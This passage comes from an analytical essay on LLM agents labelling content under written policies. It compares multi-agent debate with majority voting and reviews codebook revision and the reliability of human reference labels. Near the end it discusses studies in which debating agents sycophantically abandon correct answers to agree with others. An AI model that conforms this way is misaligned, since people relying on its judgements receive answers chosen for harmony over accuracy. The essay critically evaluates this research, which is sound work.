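The kappa is high because both coders were the same model, with no distinct personas, and they coded at temperature 0, where a model nearly always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Their kappa mostly measures how consistent GPT-4o-mini is with itself. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, ran four models twice on one set of texts, and each model's two runs agreed with a kappa between 0.87 and 0.995. A kappa of 0.85 between two human coders at least reflects agreement between different people. Kim and Mitchell acknowledge this, and warn that their coders could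 be "consistently wrong in the same way".

In the few texts where the coders disagreed or one answered "undecidable", accuracy averaged only 0.60. An operator could reasonably send those texts to a person. However, most of the mistakes must be in texts on which the coders agreed, because such conflicts were few and the average F1 was 0.68.

### Does a longer argument make better rules?

Kim and Mitchell's most surprising result is that recoding was more accurate where discussions were longer and resolved fewer conflicts. Accuracy was even higher where the coders resolved fewer conflicts correctly. Kim and Mitchell conclude that arguing over borderline cases brings out details that clarify what a code covers, and recommend a mode that provokes disagreement when a task is ambiguous.

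These are correlations across codes and collections, and differences in how clearly the codes are defined could easily produce them. Suppose one code has a very clear definition. The coders label nearly all its texts correctly and disagree only about a handful of difficult ones. Those discussions are long, often end without agreement, and often produce the wrong label when the coders do agree. Accuracy on the code as a whole is still high because the other texts were easy. With a vaguer code, the coders also disagree about easy texts and settle those quickly, but accuracy is lower across all texts. Long discussions and accurate labels would then go together even if discussion did nothing to improve the labels.

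This explanation also fits the finding about correct resolutions better. If the new rules were responsible for the benefit, rules from correctly resolved conflicts should have helped more than rules from badly resolved ones. Nobody deliberately varied the length of the discussions or told the coders to take opposite sides, so the recommended mode remains untested.

In the same paper, discussion improved the coding more where the coders had often answered "undecidable" at first, and where few conflicts and few "undecidable" answers remained after recoding. These correlations are what one would expect if good rules settle uncertain cases. But the main text reports only the correlations, not the improvement itself, so it doesn't show whether the rules helped on average.

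Accuracy was also higher for codes with short definitions. In the court cases, the article against torture is one sentence long, while the article on fair trials has several paragraphs. Long rules tend to cover complicated matters, which are harder to label however they are worded. Kim and Mitchell tried to adjust for complexity and still found the effect, but 20 codes are too few to justify removing an exception from a policy just to shorten it.

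The two experiments are compatible because they scored different things. Borchers and colleagues scored the label that each discussion reached under a fixed codebook, while Kim and Mitchell scored a new round of labelling on all the texts with extra rules. A discussion could fail to improve a disputed label but still produce a useful rule, or it could settle one case correctly with a rule that is much too broad for the others. Neither experiment included a comparison with rules that one model wrote without any discussion.

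They also used models that are now old. GPT-4o-mini dates from July 2024, and the strongest of the six open models is a version of DeepSeek-R1 from early 2025. Current models would probably give reasons when told to, so the silence in the tutoring conversations may not recur. Copies of the same model probably still agree closely, since Liu and colleagues saw this in models from 2026.

### Who supplies the missing rule

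A more recent experiment with stronger models suggests that disagreement among models is useful for finding the gaps in a codebook but poor for filling them. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) started from an early codebook with 29 codes for what tutors do. Six models from six makers used it to code 6,595 utterances separately. The researchers then picked the utterances on which the models disagreed most, and GPT-5.6 Sol used them to write several new versions of the codebook. The six models coded another 4,032 utterances with each version.

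| Codebook | Match with experts' labels |
|---|---:|
| Early version | 53.4% |
| Rewritten by the model alone | 53.1% |
| Model's rewrite, partly edited by experts | 53.7% |
| Rewritten from experts' answers to questions | 60.5% |
| Rewritten from experts' labels and reasons | 64.9% |
| Experts' own version after six months | 57.8% |

When GPT-5.6 Sol worked alone, it had the disputed utterances and each model's reasons for its label. A discussion would provide much the same material, although here the models never replied to one another. The material didn't help, and He and colleagues suggest, convincingly, that the model could identify where the boundary was unclear but had to guess which side the experts wanted.

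Two experts then labelled 60 disputed utterances each and gave a reason for every label, which took each of them a little under three hours. The models did better with a codebook rewritten from those reasons than with the one the experts had revised themselves. Most of the improvement was on the ten codes that had divided the models most, where F1 rose from 0.30 to 0.57.

Three hours makes the process look faster than it is, because these experts had already spent six months on the project and had made the labels used in the test. The experiment measures how quickly people can write down a view they already hold. However, a policy team that knows what it means by "weapon" but has never spelled it out is in the same position.

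Asking the experts to correct the model's draft was a poor use of their time. They edited only 12 entries, whereas their labels and reasons led to changes in 24, so some of the gap between the two methods may come from the number of entries changed. Still, a marketplace whose agents propose rules for a manager to approve should expect less from the manager's review than from having the manager decide some of the hard listings and explain why.

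*When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) recommends revising the codebook only when a review of the texts finds a recurring, fixable fault in the wording. If the rule was clear and the model misapplied it, the researchers record the error and leave the wording alone. They also leave it alone if people gave similar texts different labels, since a rule written to fit those labels would copy the inconsistency. If the codebook lacks the criterion that would separate the cases, rewording can't supply it. Kim and Mitchell's coders instead wrote a rule after every conflict they resolved, so one coder's mistake could end up in the instructions for both.

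The agents' reasons can help identify faults in the codebook's wording. Tajik and colleagues, whose team overlaps with that of Borchers and colleagues, compared the reasons given by nearly 10,000 pairs of agents coding the tutoring sessions. In about 3% of the pairs, the agents chose different codes for almost the same reasons. In one such case, the speaker told a student to "use what you learned from the first one" to do the second. One agent coded the remark as both an instruction and a reference to prior knowledge, while the other applied only the second code. Their interpretations of the remark were the same, so the codebook's owner could settle the disagreement by stating whether a remark can have both codes. Tajik and colleagues didn't test whether such revisions improve the labels.

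A clearer codebook can greatly improve agreement. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated labelling tasks from 14 political science studies and found that models disagreed with one another mainly on the texts that people also disagreed on. For one task they wrote more explicit rules, and agreement among three human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 on a scale similar to kappa. The three coders were the researchers themselves, who had written the rules and were labelling the same texts a second time, so part of that rise may come from having worked on the rules together. Most of the recent models, which had no such advantage, also agreed more with the human coders under the new rules. Two small older models did worse, apparently because they could not handle the longer instructions.

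### A blind check on the human labels

All of these scores treat the labels that people agreed on as correct. Liu and colleagues tested that assumption. After three rounds of practice and discussion, three people with a background in education coded 2,560 messages from an AI platform for teachers, using a codebook with 72 codes. Five models coded the same messages. An education researcher who had taken no part in the coding then compared 855 pairs of code sets without knowing the source of either set. For each pair, the researcher chose the better set, both or neither.

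In 555 of the pairs, one set came from a person and the other from a model. The expert had a preference in 515 of these, choosing the human set 265 times (51.5%) and the model's 250 times. A conventional evaluation would have put the models well behind, because the overlap between two sets averaged 0.52 for two people and 0.30 for a person and a model. Liu and colleagues measured overlap as the number of codes in both sets divided by the number in either.

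The models differed widely, although the overall result was even. The expert preferred Claude Opus 4.8 to the human coders in 58.8% of the decided pairs and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 57.8%, but with about a hundred pairs for each model, those leads could be due to chance. GPT-5.5 was level with the human coders. GPT-4o won 39.8% of its pairs and Claude Haiku 4.5 won 37.3%, so a different choice of five models would have changed the overall result.

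On some codes, the expert rejected a reading that the human coders shared. The human coders agreed fairly well about when a message was asking for an entire lesson plan. But when models and people differed on that code, the expert supported it in 56% of the cases where a model had applied it and 32% of those where a person had. People did much better on other codes, such as "tiered scaffolding" (adapting support to students' different levels), where the figures were 27% for models and 86% for people. Half of the codes had 18 or fewer disputed pairs, so the result for any single code is uncertain.

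Liu and colleagues interpret the lesson-plan result as a sign that the human coders were all too cautious, which was hidden because they agreed with each other. That is possible, but the coders had also written the definitions and discussed borderline cases in practice rounds that the expert did not attend. The coders may have decided in those rounds to keep the code for complete lessons. If so, the narrow reading was the intended one, and the expert's preference shows only that the written definition allowed a broader one. There was also only one expert, and another might have chosen differently.

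This distinction matters a lot for a policy. Suppose the marketplace's reviewers agreed in a meeting that lamps made from shell casings are allowed, but nobody added this to the policy. An outsider who reads the policy would agree with a model that labels the lamps "violates". But the marketplace still wants the reviewers' label, so the policy needs correcting.

Human consensus is a weaker reference than most of these experiments assume. Some of the "errors" behind Kim and Mitchell's 0.68 are probably defensible labels, as they acknowledge. But agreement among models can't replace human consensus. When all five of Liu and colleagues' models applied a code to a message, the human coders had also applied it only 63% of the time. The remaining cases could be codes that people missed or mistakes that all five models share, and Liu and colleagues don't report a blind check of them.

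An operator could run that check on its own policy. It would show the policy's owner both labels for each case where the agents all disagree with the reference label, without revealing the source of either, and ask the owner to choose one and explain why. The sample should also include cases where the agents and the reference label agree, because looking only at disagreements can't reveal mistakes that the two share.

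## Debate compared with a simple majority vote

The alternative to debate that uses the least compute is a majority vote, which asks several model instances separately for a label and takes the most common one. If a debate beats a single agent, the improvement may come from having several answers rather than from the arguments. One way to test this is to take a majority vote of the agents' first answers, before any agent has read another's, and compare it with the outcome of the debate.

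Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, did this with five copies of a small open-weight model, either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1 8B. The debates lasted two, three or five rounds and used three layouts. In the decentralised layout, each agent reads every other agent's last answer, while in the sparse layout it reads only its neighbours' last answers. In the centralised layout, a central agent reads all the answers and writes the updated one. The seven benchmarks cover arithmetic, school maths problems, medical and logic exams, sentence completion, common sense, and preferences between pairs of chatbot conversations.

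The table gives average accuracy. "Best debate" is the combination of layout and length with the highest average over all seven benchmarks. The columns without maths leave out arithmetic and the school problems.

| | Qwen, all seven | Qwen, without maths | Llama, all seven | Llama, without maths |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One agent | 0.721 | 0.672 | 0.620 | 0.574 |
| Best debate | 0.738 | 0.703 | 0.699 | 0.646 |
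| Vote of five | 0.769 | 0.691 | 0.724 | 0.661 |

Over all seven benchmarks, the vote scores higher than debate with both models, although it uses five answers and even a two-round decentralised debate uses fifteen. Qwen's result depends entirely on the two maths benchmarks. On the other five, its best debate scores about a point higher than the vote, while for Llama the vote is still ahead by about a point and a half.

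Voting works unusually well for maths because wrong answers to a sum are scattered over many numbers, so the correct answer can be the most common one even if fewer than half the agents give it. On arithmetic, the vote raised Qwen's accuracy from 81% to 99%. When a policy has only two labels, every agent that is wrong about the letter opener gives the same wrong label, so the correct label wins only if more than half the agents choose it.

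The benchmark closest to a policy judgement is HH-RLHF, in which people marked the more helpful and less harmful of two conversations. Choi and colleagues used 300 pairs. The majority vote matched the human choice on 48.7% of pairs with Qwen and 49.7% with Llama, while debate matched it on 44.3% to 54.0%. Debate scored higher than the vote for the same model in nine of eighteen results. The largest lead was 4.3 points, or 13 pairs. This is no evidence that debate helps, because a score near 50% on 300 pairs has a margin of error of almost six points, and the lead is the best of eighteen results.

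Guessing would score 50% here, so the agents had hardly any skill for either method to improve. The prompt asked which conversation was "relatively more helpful and/or harmless" and gave no rule for weighing helpfulness against harmlessness. Three GPT-4 agents did a little better, scoring 56.1% with the vote and between 54.6% and 55.8% with debates.

How the program extracts the answer from an agent's reply can change whether debate or the vote scores higher. Choi and colleagues told each agent to end with its answer in a fixed format. On the school maths problems, debate then scored 88.7% and the vote 94.0%. When they extracted answers with the method from Du and colleagues' original debate work, debate scored 75.3% and the vote 67.0%. Some of debate's early advantage may therefore have come from the program misreading correct answers. Comparisons of the two methods on policy labels should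 count the replies from which the program could extract no label.

### Nine answers against nine answers

A debate of three agents that each answer three times produces nine answers, so the fair comparison is a vote of nine.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) compared debate with a simple majority vote, using 23 open-weight models. Each benchmark had 100 questions, and the table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

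| Task | One agent | Debate | Vote of nine |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| School maths | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| Academic questions | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| Common sense | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

Debate looks worthwhile on three of the four tasks when compared with one agent, but it only matches the majority vote on three and trails it by 2.3 points on common sense. The debates also used 3.4 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models process and operators pay for), because agents read one another's answers as well as writing their own.

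These debates initially scored 1.8 points below the majority vote. Long transcripts had exceeded some models' context windows, the limit on how much text a model can take in, without raising an error. Fixing this brought debate about level with the vote. A debate over a long policy and a long conversation could easily run into the same problem.

Debate didn't beat voting when teams mixed different models, either. Ferreira and colleagues formed 80 teams of three different models and compared each team's debate with a vote among nine answers from the same three models. The debates averaged 88.4% and the votes 89.4%. Using the same models for both methods is a better test than comparing a mixed team with copies of one model, because a mixed vote also benefits from the stronger members and the variety of errors.

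One of their findings does favour debate. When most agents in a mixed team began with a wrong answer, debate overturned that majority 63.7% of the time, compared with 42.9% for teams made up of copies of one model. A vote on the same first answers can never overturn the majority. Debates also overturn correct majorities, which is presumably why the overall results for debate and voting are so close, but ambiguous cases may need a method that can correct a wrong majority.

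Debating agents also have less room to reason when the messages they read from each other count toward the same token limit. *Think More or Read More?* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) compared debates and votes that had the same number of agents and the same token window for each agent, and varied both numbers. The vote matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 settings, and debate was significantly better in 0.5%. The gap nearly disappeared with large windows. A short listing and a short policy would leave plenty of room, so the token limit should matter less to the marketplace than to someone who works with long documents.

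An operator considering debate should compare it with a majority vote that uses the same models, the same policy instructions and at least as many answers. If a stronger judge decides the debate's final label, that judge should also review the vote's result. The comparison adds little computation because the debate's first answers can count toward the vote.

### Why belief stays at 0.6 on average

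Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation of why debate adds so little. In their model, an agent's belief consists of one positive number for each label. To answer, the agent draws a set of label probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with those numbers as its parameters, then draws a label using those probabilities. Overall, the probability that it gives a label is that label's number divided by the total. After each round, the agent adds one to a label's number for each answer it read that gave that label.

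Suppose that the correct label for the letter opener is "allowed", and that five identical agents each begin with 3 for "allowed" and 2 for "violates". Each then has a probability of 3/5, or 0.6, of giving the correct label. All five answer, and each adds the five answers, its own included, to its numbers. On average three of the five are correct, which makes the new belief (3 + 3) / (5 + 5), still 0.6. A single debate can go either way:

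| Correct answers out of five | Probability | New belief in the correct label |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.077 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.230 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.346 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.259 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.078 | 0.8 |

The probability-weighted average of the last column is exactly 0.6. Mathematicians call a quantity like this a martingale, meaning that its expected next value, given everything so far, is its present value. A gambler in a fair game, for example, may win or lose a lot in one evening, but playing more rounds doesn't raise the expected amount of money they end up with.

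The theorem is about each agent's belief, but the system records a vote. In this example, a vote on the first answers is correct 68.3% of the time. After one round of debate, this falls to 66.7%, because the five agents' beliefs have moved up or down together and their errors coincide more. The chance that all five give the same label rises from 8.8% to 12.3%.

The proof requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads. This holds when identical agents all read one another. It can fail in sparse debates, where agents read only their neighbours, because an agent far from the only agent with the correct answer never counts that answer. In a test on the logic exam, though, sparse debates still behaved almost like a martingale.

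As further evidence, Choi and colleagues plot the agents' average accuracy in each round, and most of the lines are nearly flat. Qwen's agents got 80.2% of the medical questions right in both the first round and the fifth. But the lines apparently start after the first exchange, which can change accuracy a lot. A single Qwen agent got 81% of the arithmetic problems right, while agents in the first round of debate averaged 54%. On common-sense questions, Llama's accuracy rose from 68% for a single agent to 72% in the first round. Ferreira and colleagues also found that nearly all the benefit of debate came from the first exchange. The martingale seems to describe the later rounds well, but not the first exchange, which matters most.

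A bigger limitation is that the agents in the model count answers and ignore reasons. If one agent cites the permitted shell-casing lamps as a reason to allow the letter opener, this adds one to the count for "allowed", just as it would if the agent had given no reason. The theorem therefore shows that agents gain nothing on average by counting one another's labels, but it doesn't show whether they gain from good arguments.

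### When five votes are worse than one

Voting itself also has limits. If each of five independent judges is right with probability p, at least three are right with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If five judges vote independently and each is correct with probability 0.6, the majority is correct with probability 0.683. If each is correct with probability 0.45, the majority's probability falls to 0.407, so the vote is less accurate than a single judge. Adding judges strengthens both effects. With 25 judges, the probabilities are about 0.85 and 0.31.

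Choi and colleagues' voting theorem assumes that the correct label is each agent's most likely answer, which is reasonable for easy cases but doubtful for ambiguous ones. Suppose the marketplace judges converted weapons by their present use, but models have learned from general writing that a bayonet is a weapon. Most of them will then lean towards "violates", and a majority vote will produce the wrong label more often than a single model would. Overall accuracy can hide this, as it can with debate. If each judge is right with probability 0.9 on 800 clear listings and 0.45 on 200 ambiguous ones, voting raises overall accuracy from 81% to 87%, but the number of ambiguous listings labelled correctly falls from 90 to 81.

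The step from 0.6 to 0.683 also assumes that each sample has a 0.6 chance of being right on any given listing. Five samples from one model on one listing are independent, because each run starts from the same prompt with fresh randomness. But a model that is right 60% of the time overall is usually right nearly every time on some listings and wrong nearly every time on others, and taking more samples won't change the majority label on either kind.

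Across a whole collection, this variation appears as correlated errors. Nguyen and colleagues convert the correlation ρ into an effective number of independent votes from n judges:

effective votes = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1))

Kohli found a correlation of about 0.44 for models from the same maker. At that correlation, five judges are equivalent to 1.8 independent judges, and no number of judges is equivalent to more than 2.3. If a beta distribution describes how a model's chance of being right varies between listings, a vote of five raises average accuracy only from 0.6 to about 0.61, whereas five independent votes would raise it by eight points. Debate may therefore beat a majority vote more easily on policy labels than on maths, where voting improves accuracy much more.

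### A theorem in favour of debate

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, reach the opposite conclusion from Choi and colleagues. They offer a proof that debate among judges beats a vote on the judges' first answers, and in their experiments it often does.

Their model gives each judge beliefs about "latent concepts", meaning possible interpretations of the task. For the letter opener, these could be "judge by origin" and "judge by present use". A judge reads the other responses, estimates how likely each would be under each interpretation, and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. A response therefore changes the judge's beliefs more if it fits one interpretation much better than the other.

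The proof rests on five assumptions:

- Judges who adopt the true interpretation are more likely to give the correct label.
- The case itself is more probable under the true interpretation than under any other.
- No judge rules out any interpretation at the start.
- Once the interpretation is fixed, the judges' responses are independent.
- At least one first response fits the true interpretation better than any other, which gives the debate a correct seed.

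Suppose a judge considers the two interpretations equally likely at first, and "present use" is the right one. Four responses are equally likely under both. The fifth mentions the shell-casing lamps and is three times as likely under "present use" as under the other interpretation. The judge's odds move to three to one, so its belief in the right interpretation rises from 50% to 75%. If the first four responses had said "violates" and the fifth "allowed", an agent's belief in Choi and colleagues' model would have fallen from 0.6 to 0.4.

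Yoa, Sim and colleagues, whose own debate system appears below, contrast the two results by saying that one assumes symmetry and the other assumes a correct seed. The seed does separate them, but only if it includes a recognisable reason. In the martingale example, at least one of the five agents gives the correct label 99% of the time, yet belief doesn't rise on average because a correct answer carries no more weight than a wrong one. The important assumption is that judges can tell from a response that it comes from the right interpretation.

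Hu and colleagues prove that a seed makes the next round better than it would otherwise have been. They conclude from this that each round is better than the last, which doesn't follow. If the other four responses each fit "judge by origin" one and a half times as well as "present use", together they outweigh the seed, and belief in the right interpretation falls from 50% to 37%. Without the seed it would have fallen to 16%.

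The proof also caps the accuracy of a vote at the average accuracy of one judge plus an error term that supposedly becomes negligible for large panels. This ignores the benefit of voting. If independent judges are each right 60% of the time, the majority of a large enough panel is almost always right, so the error term approaches 40 percentage points.

For policies, the most doubtful assumption is that a true interpretation exists, because a rule as brief as "No weapons" may not have one. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their first assumption may weaken when a task is highly ambiguous.

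### Seven judges, up to ten rounds

The experiments are more persuasive than the proof. Hu and colleagues used seven copies of a model as judges. Each judge saw the others' assessments and reasons but was told to make its own assessment. The debate ended when all seven agreed, or with a vote if they still disagreed after ten rounds.

Debate scored higher than a majority vote of seven in 15 of 22 combinations of model and benchmark, lower in six and the same in one. Most of the differences were within the margins of error. The largest difference favoured the vote. On a test of whether statements about sport are plausible, Llama 3.1 8B scored 81.8% with a vote and 74.0% with debate.

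LLMBar, where debate beat majority vote with all four models, is closer to policy work. The judge decides which of two responses better follows an instruction. In one case the instruction is to answer "What is a bomb?" while avoiding safety issues. One response is a single-sentence definition, and the other adds that bombs may contain TNT or dynamite.

| Model | One judge | Vote of seven | Debate |
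|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.0% | 57.8% | 58.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65.6% | 66.2% | 69.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.7% | 60.3% | 62.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 76.7% | 77.8% | 81.8% |

Voting adds about a point at most, as expected if the judges' errors are strongly correlated, while debate adds up to five. The vote uses only seven answers, whereas the debate uses 77, because each of the seven judges answers once and then again in each of ten rounds. But if seven votes were hardly better than one, another seventy probably wouldn't have matched debate. These are the best results for debate over a vote on a task that resembles applying a written rule, and they should be repeated with a current model and a vote that uses as many answers as the debate.

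Assigning debaters opposite sides didn't work as well. Hu and colleagues also tested an earlier system in which debaters argue for and against before a judge. With Gemini, it scored below the majority vote on all five benchmarks, with 73.9% on LLMBar. They suspect that this format gives the debater defending the wrong answer an equal chance to persuade the judge.

Agreement among judges was a poor guide to accuracy in these debates. On JudgeBench, which asks which of two responses is better, the number of correct judges per panel varied widely at first, but after two rounds most panels had either seven correct judges or none. Gemini's final accuracy was 68%, so nearly a third of its debates ended with the wrong label, and in most of those the judges were unanimous.

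Hu and colleagues also developed a rule for when to stop all the debates on a benchmark. After each round, their program counts the correct judges in each debate and fits a curve to the distribution of those counts. The curve is a mixture of two beta-binomial distributions, which allows for one group of panels that are mostly right and another that are mostly wrong. The program then measures the largest gap between the cumulative curves for this round and the previous round (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic). The debates stop when the gap has stayed below 0.05 for two rounds in a row.

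The adaptive rule stopped debates after two to eight rounds, and accuracy was never much more than a point lower than with ten rounds. But the rule depends on counting correct judges, which requires reference labels, so the marketplace couldn't apply it to new listings. It could use a labelled sample to choose a fixed number of rounds, though the benefit may not justify the effort. With Gemini, a fixed limit of three rounds came within about 0.6 points of the adaptive rule's accuracy on every benchmark, and the adaptive rule used between four and eight rounds.

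### Making correct answers count for more

If debate fails because correct and wrong answers influence agents equally, the remedy is to give correct answers more influence. Choi and colleagues first tested this with an "oracle" version, in which an agent that gives the correct answer keeps it for the rest of the debate. Operators could not use this method, because it requires already knowing the correct answer. Qwen's average in five-round decentralised debates rose from 0.708 to 0.829, above the majority vote's 0.769. The increase measures how much debate would gain if agents could always recognise a correct answer once they had given it.

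On the preference pairs, the oracle version reached only 0.597 in those debates. If agents had guessed afresh in each round, nearly all of them would have given the correct answer at some point and kept it, so they must have repeated the same wrong choices. They may have tended to choose whichever conversation came first, which would score about 50% because Choi and colleagues shuffled the order. Protecting correct answers helps little on cases where no agent ever gives one.

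The two practical versions use the majority answer as a substitute for the correct one. A "conformist" agent keeps its answer if it matched the majority in the last round. A "follower" adopts the last round's majority answer with 30% probability, and otherwise answers again. In the same five-round debates they averaged 0.752 and 0.758, better than ordinary debate but below a vote on the first answers. Both rules improve debate by making it more like a vote, so they share a vote's weakness. When most agents start with the wrong label, both rules help to preserve it.

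Other proposals try to favour the better answer without relying on the majority. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) gives more weight to confident agents, which raises expected accuracy if more confident agents are more likely to be right. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trains models to criticise what they read in a debate.

### Debating only when the model is unsure

Another approach is to skip most debates. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which only one agent, the leader, gives answers. The leader answers first, and the program keeps that answer if the model gave high enough probabilities to the words of its final answer. Otherwise a "devil's advocate" attacks the solution and the leader revises it. If the leader's confidence is still too low, a helper gives hints, and after that an expert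 can step in.

They tested this on maths and knowledge benchmarks. On 500 competition maths problems, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave these results.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---:|---:|
| One answer | 80.0% | 700 |
| Vote of seven | 86.4% | 5,200 |
| Ordinary debate, three agents | 74.8% | 11,800 |
| Adaptive debate | 87.2% | 1,100 |
| Vote of five adaptive debates | 88.0% | 5,400 |

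Adaptive debate beat the vote by 0.8 points, or four problems, which could easily be chance, but it used only about a fifth as many tokens. When Yoa and colleagues held five adaptive debates and voted on the results, which used nearly the same number of tokens as the simple vote, the lead grew to 1.6 points, or eight problems. GPT-4.1-mini improved less on the same problems, from 73.8% with the vote to 74.2% with adaptive debate.

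They also prove that selective debate improves on the leader alone. The guaranteed gain is the share of cases on which the leader is unsure, multiplied by the chance that a helper supplies a correct seed and by the improvement a seed brings. But the proof assumes that a seed helps and that advice without one does no harm on average, so the assumptions already contain most of the conclusion.

Yoa and colleagues mention that a small vote could replace the helper, but they don't test it. When the leader is unsure, the program could draw a few more independent answers and take a vote, with no debate. This would take about as much computation and would also leave the easy problems alone. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the gain comes from the criticism or just from the extra computation on the right problems.

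The trigger may also work badly for policies. In the maths test, when the model was at least 99% confident in every part of its answer, it was right 85.5% of the time, and the wrong answers never went to debate. Yoa and colleagues accept these errors for the sake of efficiency, since confident models are hard to correct and copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. Meta's researchers found that reasoning about a policy also pushes the probability of the final label towards 0 or 1, so an ambiguous listing might look as certain as a clear one.

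The marketplace could instead use disagreement between separate runs as the trigger. That would still miss mistakes that all the runs share, and it could start too many debates, since Wawer and Chudziak's model copies disagreed about most posts. Before paying for any debates, the marketplace could use a labelled sample of listings to measure how many of the wrong labels each trigger catches and how many debates it would start.

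## Debates in which agents give up correct answers

A debate can change many labels but barely change accuracy. Accuracy after a debate equals accuracy before it, plus the share of all labels that the debate corrected, minus the share that it spoiled. Suppose the marketplace's agents get 70 of 100 listings right at first, and the debate then corrects 10 labels and spoils 9. Nineteen labels have changed, but accuracy has risen by only one point, which could be due to chance. With 19 changes, at least 15 would have to be corrections for the gain to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

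The agents in this example aren't especially bad at debating. They corrected a third of their wrong labels (10 of 30) and lost only 13% of their right ones (9 of 70). The gain is small because they had more than twice as many right labels to lose. If p is the accuracy before the debate, r the share of wrong labels that it corrects and v the share of right labels that it loses, then

accuracy after = p + r(1 − p) − vp

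With the same r and v, a panel that starts at 90% ends at about 82%. Real agents probably give up correct answers in easy cases less often than this assumes, but a more accurate panel still has more correct answers to lose. In *SLMJury* (2026), three copies of a small model were right 87.8% of the time without debate and 87.0% of the time after it. When the copies disagreed at the start, the others persuaded the correct one to change its verdict in 35–40% of cases.

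### Mixing stronger and weaker models

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, built teams of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and the much weaker Mistral 7B. Each team answered 100 questions per benchmark, debated for two rounds and then voted, with five repetitions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the ten teams, first from a vote on the agents' initial answers and then from the vote after debate.

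| Team | Common sense | Exam questions (MMLU) | School maths |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 GPT | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| 1 of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

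Across all ten teams, accuracy fell in 21 of 30 results. Many of the differences are within the margin of error, but all ten teams got worse on the common-sense task, which is hard to attribute to chance. Two Llama agents with one Mistral agent lost about seven or eight points on every task. The weaker Mistral agent doesn't fully explain that loss, since three Llama agents also lost about four points on each task.

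The largest gain in the table, 5.6 points on the exam questions for the team with one of each model, is doubtful because the team's starting score was suspiciously low. Replacing its Llama agent with a second Mistral raises the accuracy of the first vote from 57.8% to 65.8%, even though Mistral is a far weaker model. Perhaps the program broke three-way ties in favour of whichever agent came first.

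Wynn and colleagues also tracked individual answers and found that more agents went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The losses grew in the second round. An agent was most likely to give up a correct answer when neither of the other two agents shared it.

The researchers tried to stop agents from giving up correct answers by offering them a payoff. Political scientists had found that people's answers to factual questions become less partisan when a correct answer earns a bonus. So the new prompt told agents that each correct answer earned a fixed payoff and that their goal was to maximise the total. The agents gave up correct answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often. This isn't so surprising, because the prompt didn't help agents work out which answer was right, and an agent that can't tell may maximise its expected payoff by siding with the majority.

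### Peacemakers and troublemakers

*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) blames sycophancy for agents giving up correct answers, and defines it as excessive agreement with another agent that puts harmony ahead of the task. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-5-mini read each exchange and scored the agent's sycophancy from 0 (independent reasoning) to 100 (pure echo). On common-sense questions, the score correlated at 0.902 with how often agents abandoned a correct answer during a disagreement.

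That high correlation doesn't show that a preference for harmony caused the losses, because the two measures overlap. GPT-5-mini was instructed to look for agents that changed their answers to match others, and an agent that abandons a correct answer in a disagreement has usually done that. Agents may also change their answers without anyone to agree with. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) reports that one repeated wrong answer with no speaker attached swayed a model 91.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for one named speaker.

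A third debater helped. On MMLU-Pro, a harder exam, two copies of Qwen scored 66.6% after five rounds, no better than one copy alone, while three copies scored 72.1%. Yao and colleagues also measured how often debates that began in disagreement, with at least one agent correct, failed to end with every agent correct. This failure rate fell from 63% with two debaters to 32% with three.

The paper concludes that larger groups resist sycophancy better, but the rate at which agents give up correct answers would have fallen even if the agents were just as sycophantic. In a disagreement among three agents, two may be right, and an agent that follows the majority then ends up with the correct answer. This can't happen with two agents, because at most one of them is right when they disagree. A vote on the three agents' first answers would have shown how much of the gain came from this effect, but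 the paper doesn't report one.

The personas had a fairly small effect. Yao and colleagues wrote eight, from a "troublemaker" that puts accuracy before agreement to a "peacemaker" that tries to please the other agents, even at the expense of the facts. Two Qwen debaters scored between 82.0% and 83.9% on common sense across all combinations, and scored lowest when both were peacemakers. Qwen paired with Llama scored between 79.0% and 82.1%, and did best when both were troublemakers. A single Qwen agent scored 85.5%, higher than any of these pairs.

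Yao and colleagues recommend mixing peacemakers with troublemakers, but their evidence is weak. They tried up to 81 combinations on the same questions, and the best combination in such a search will usually score a little higher than it would on new questions. Their advice to stop after two or three rounds has better support, because agents echoed one another more as the debates went on.

### Debate against a second look

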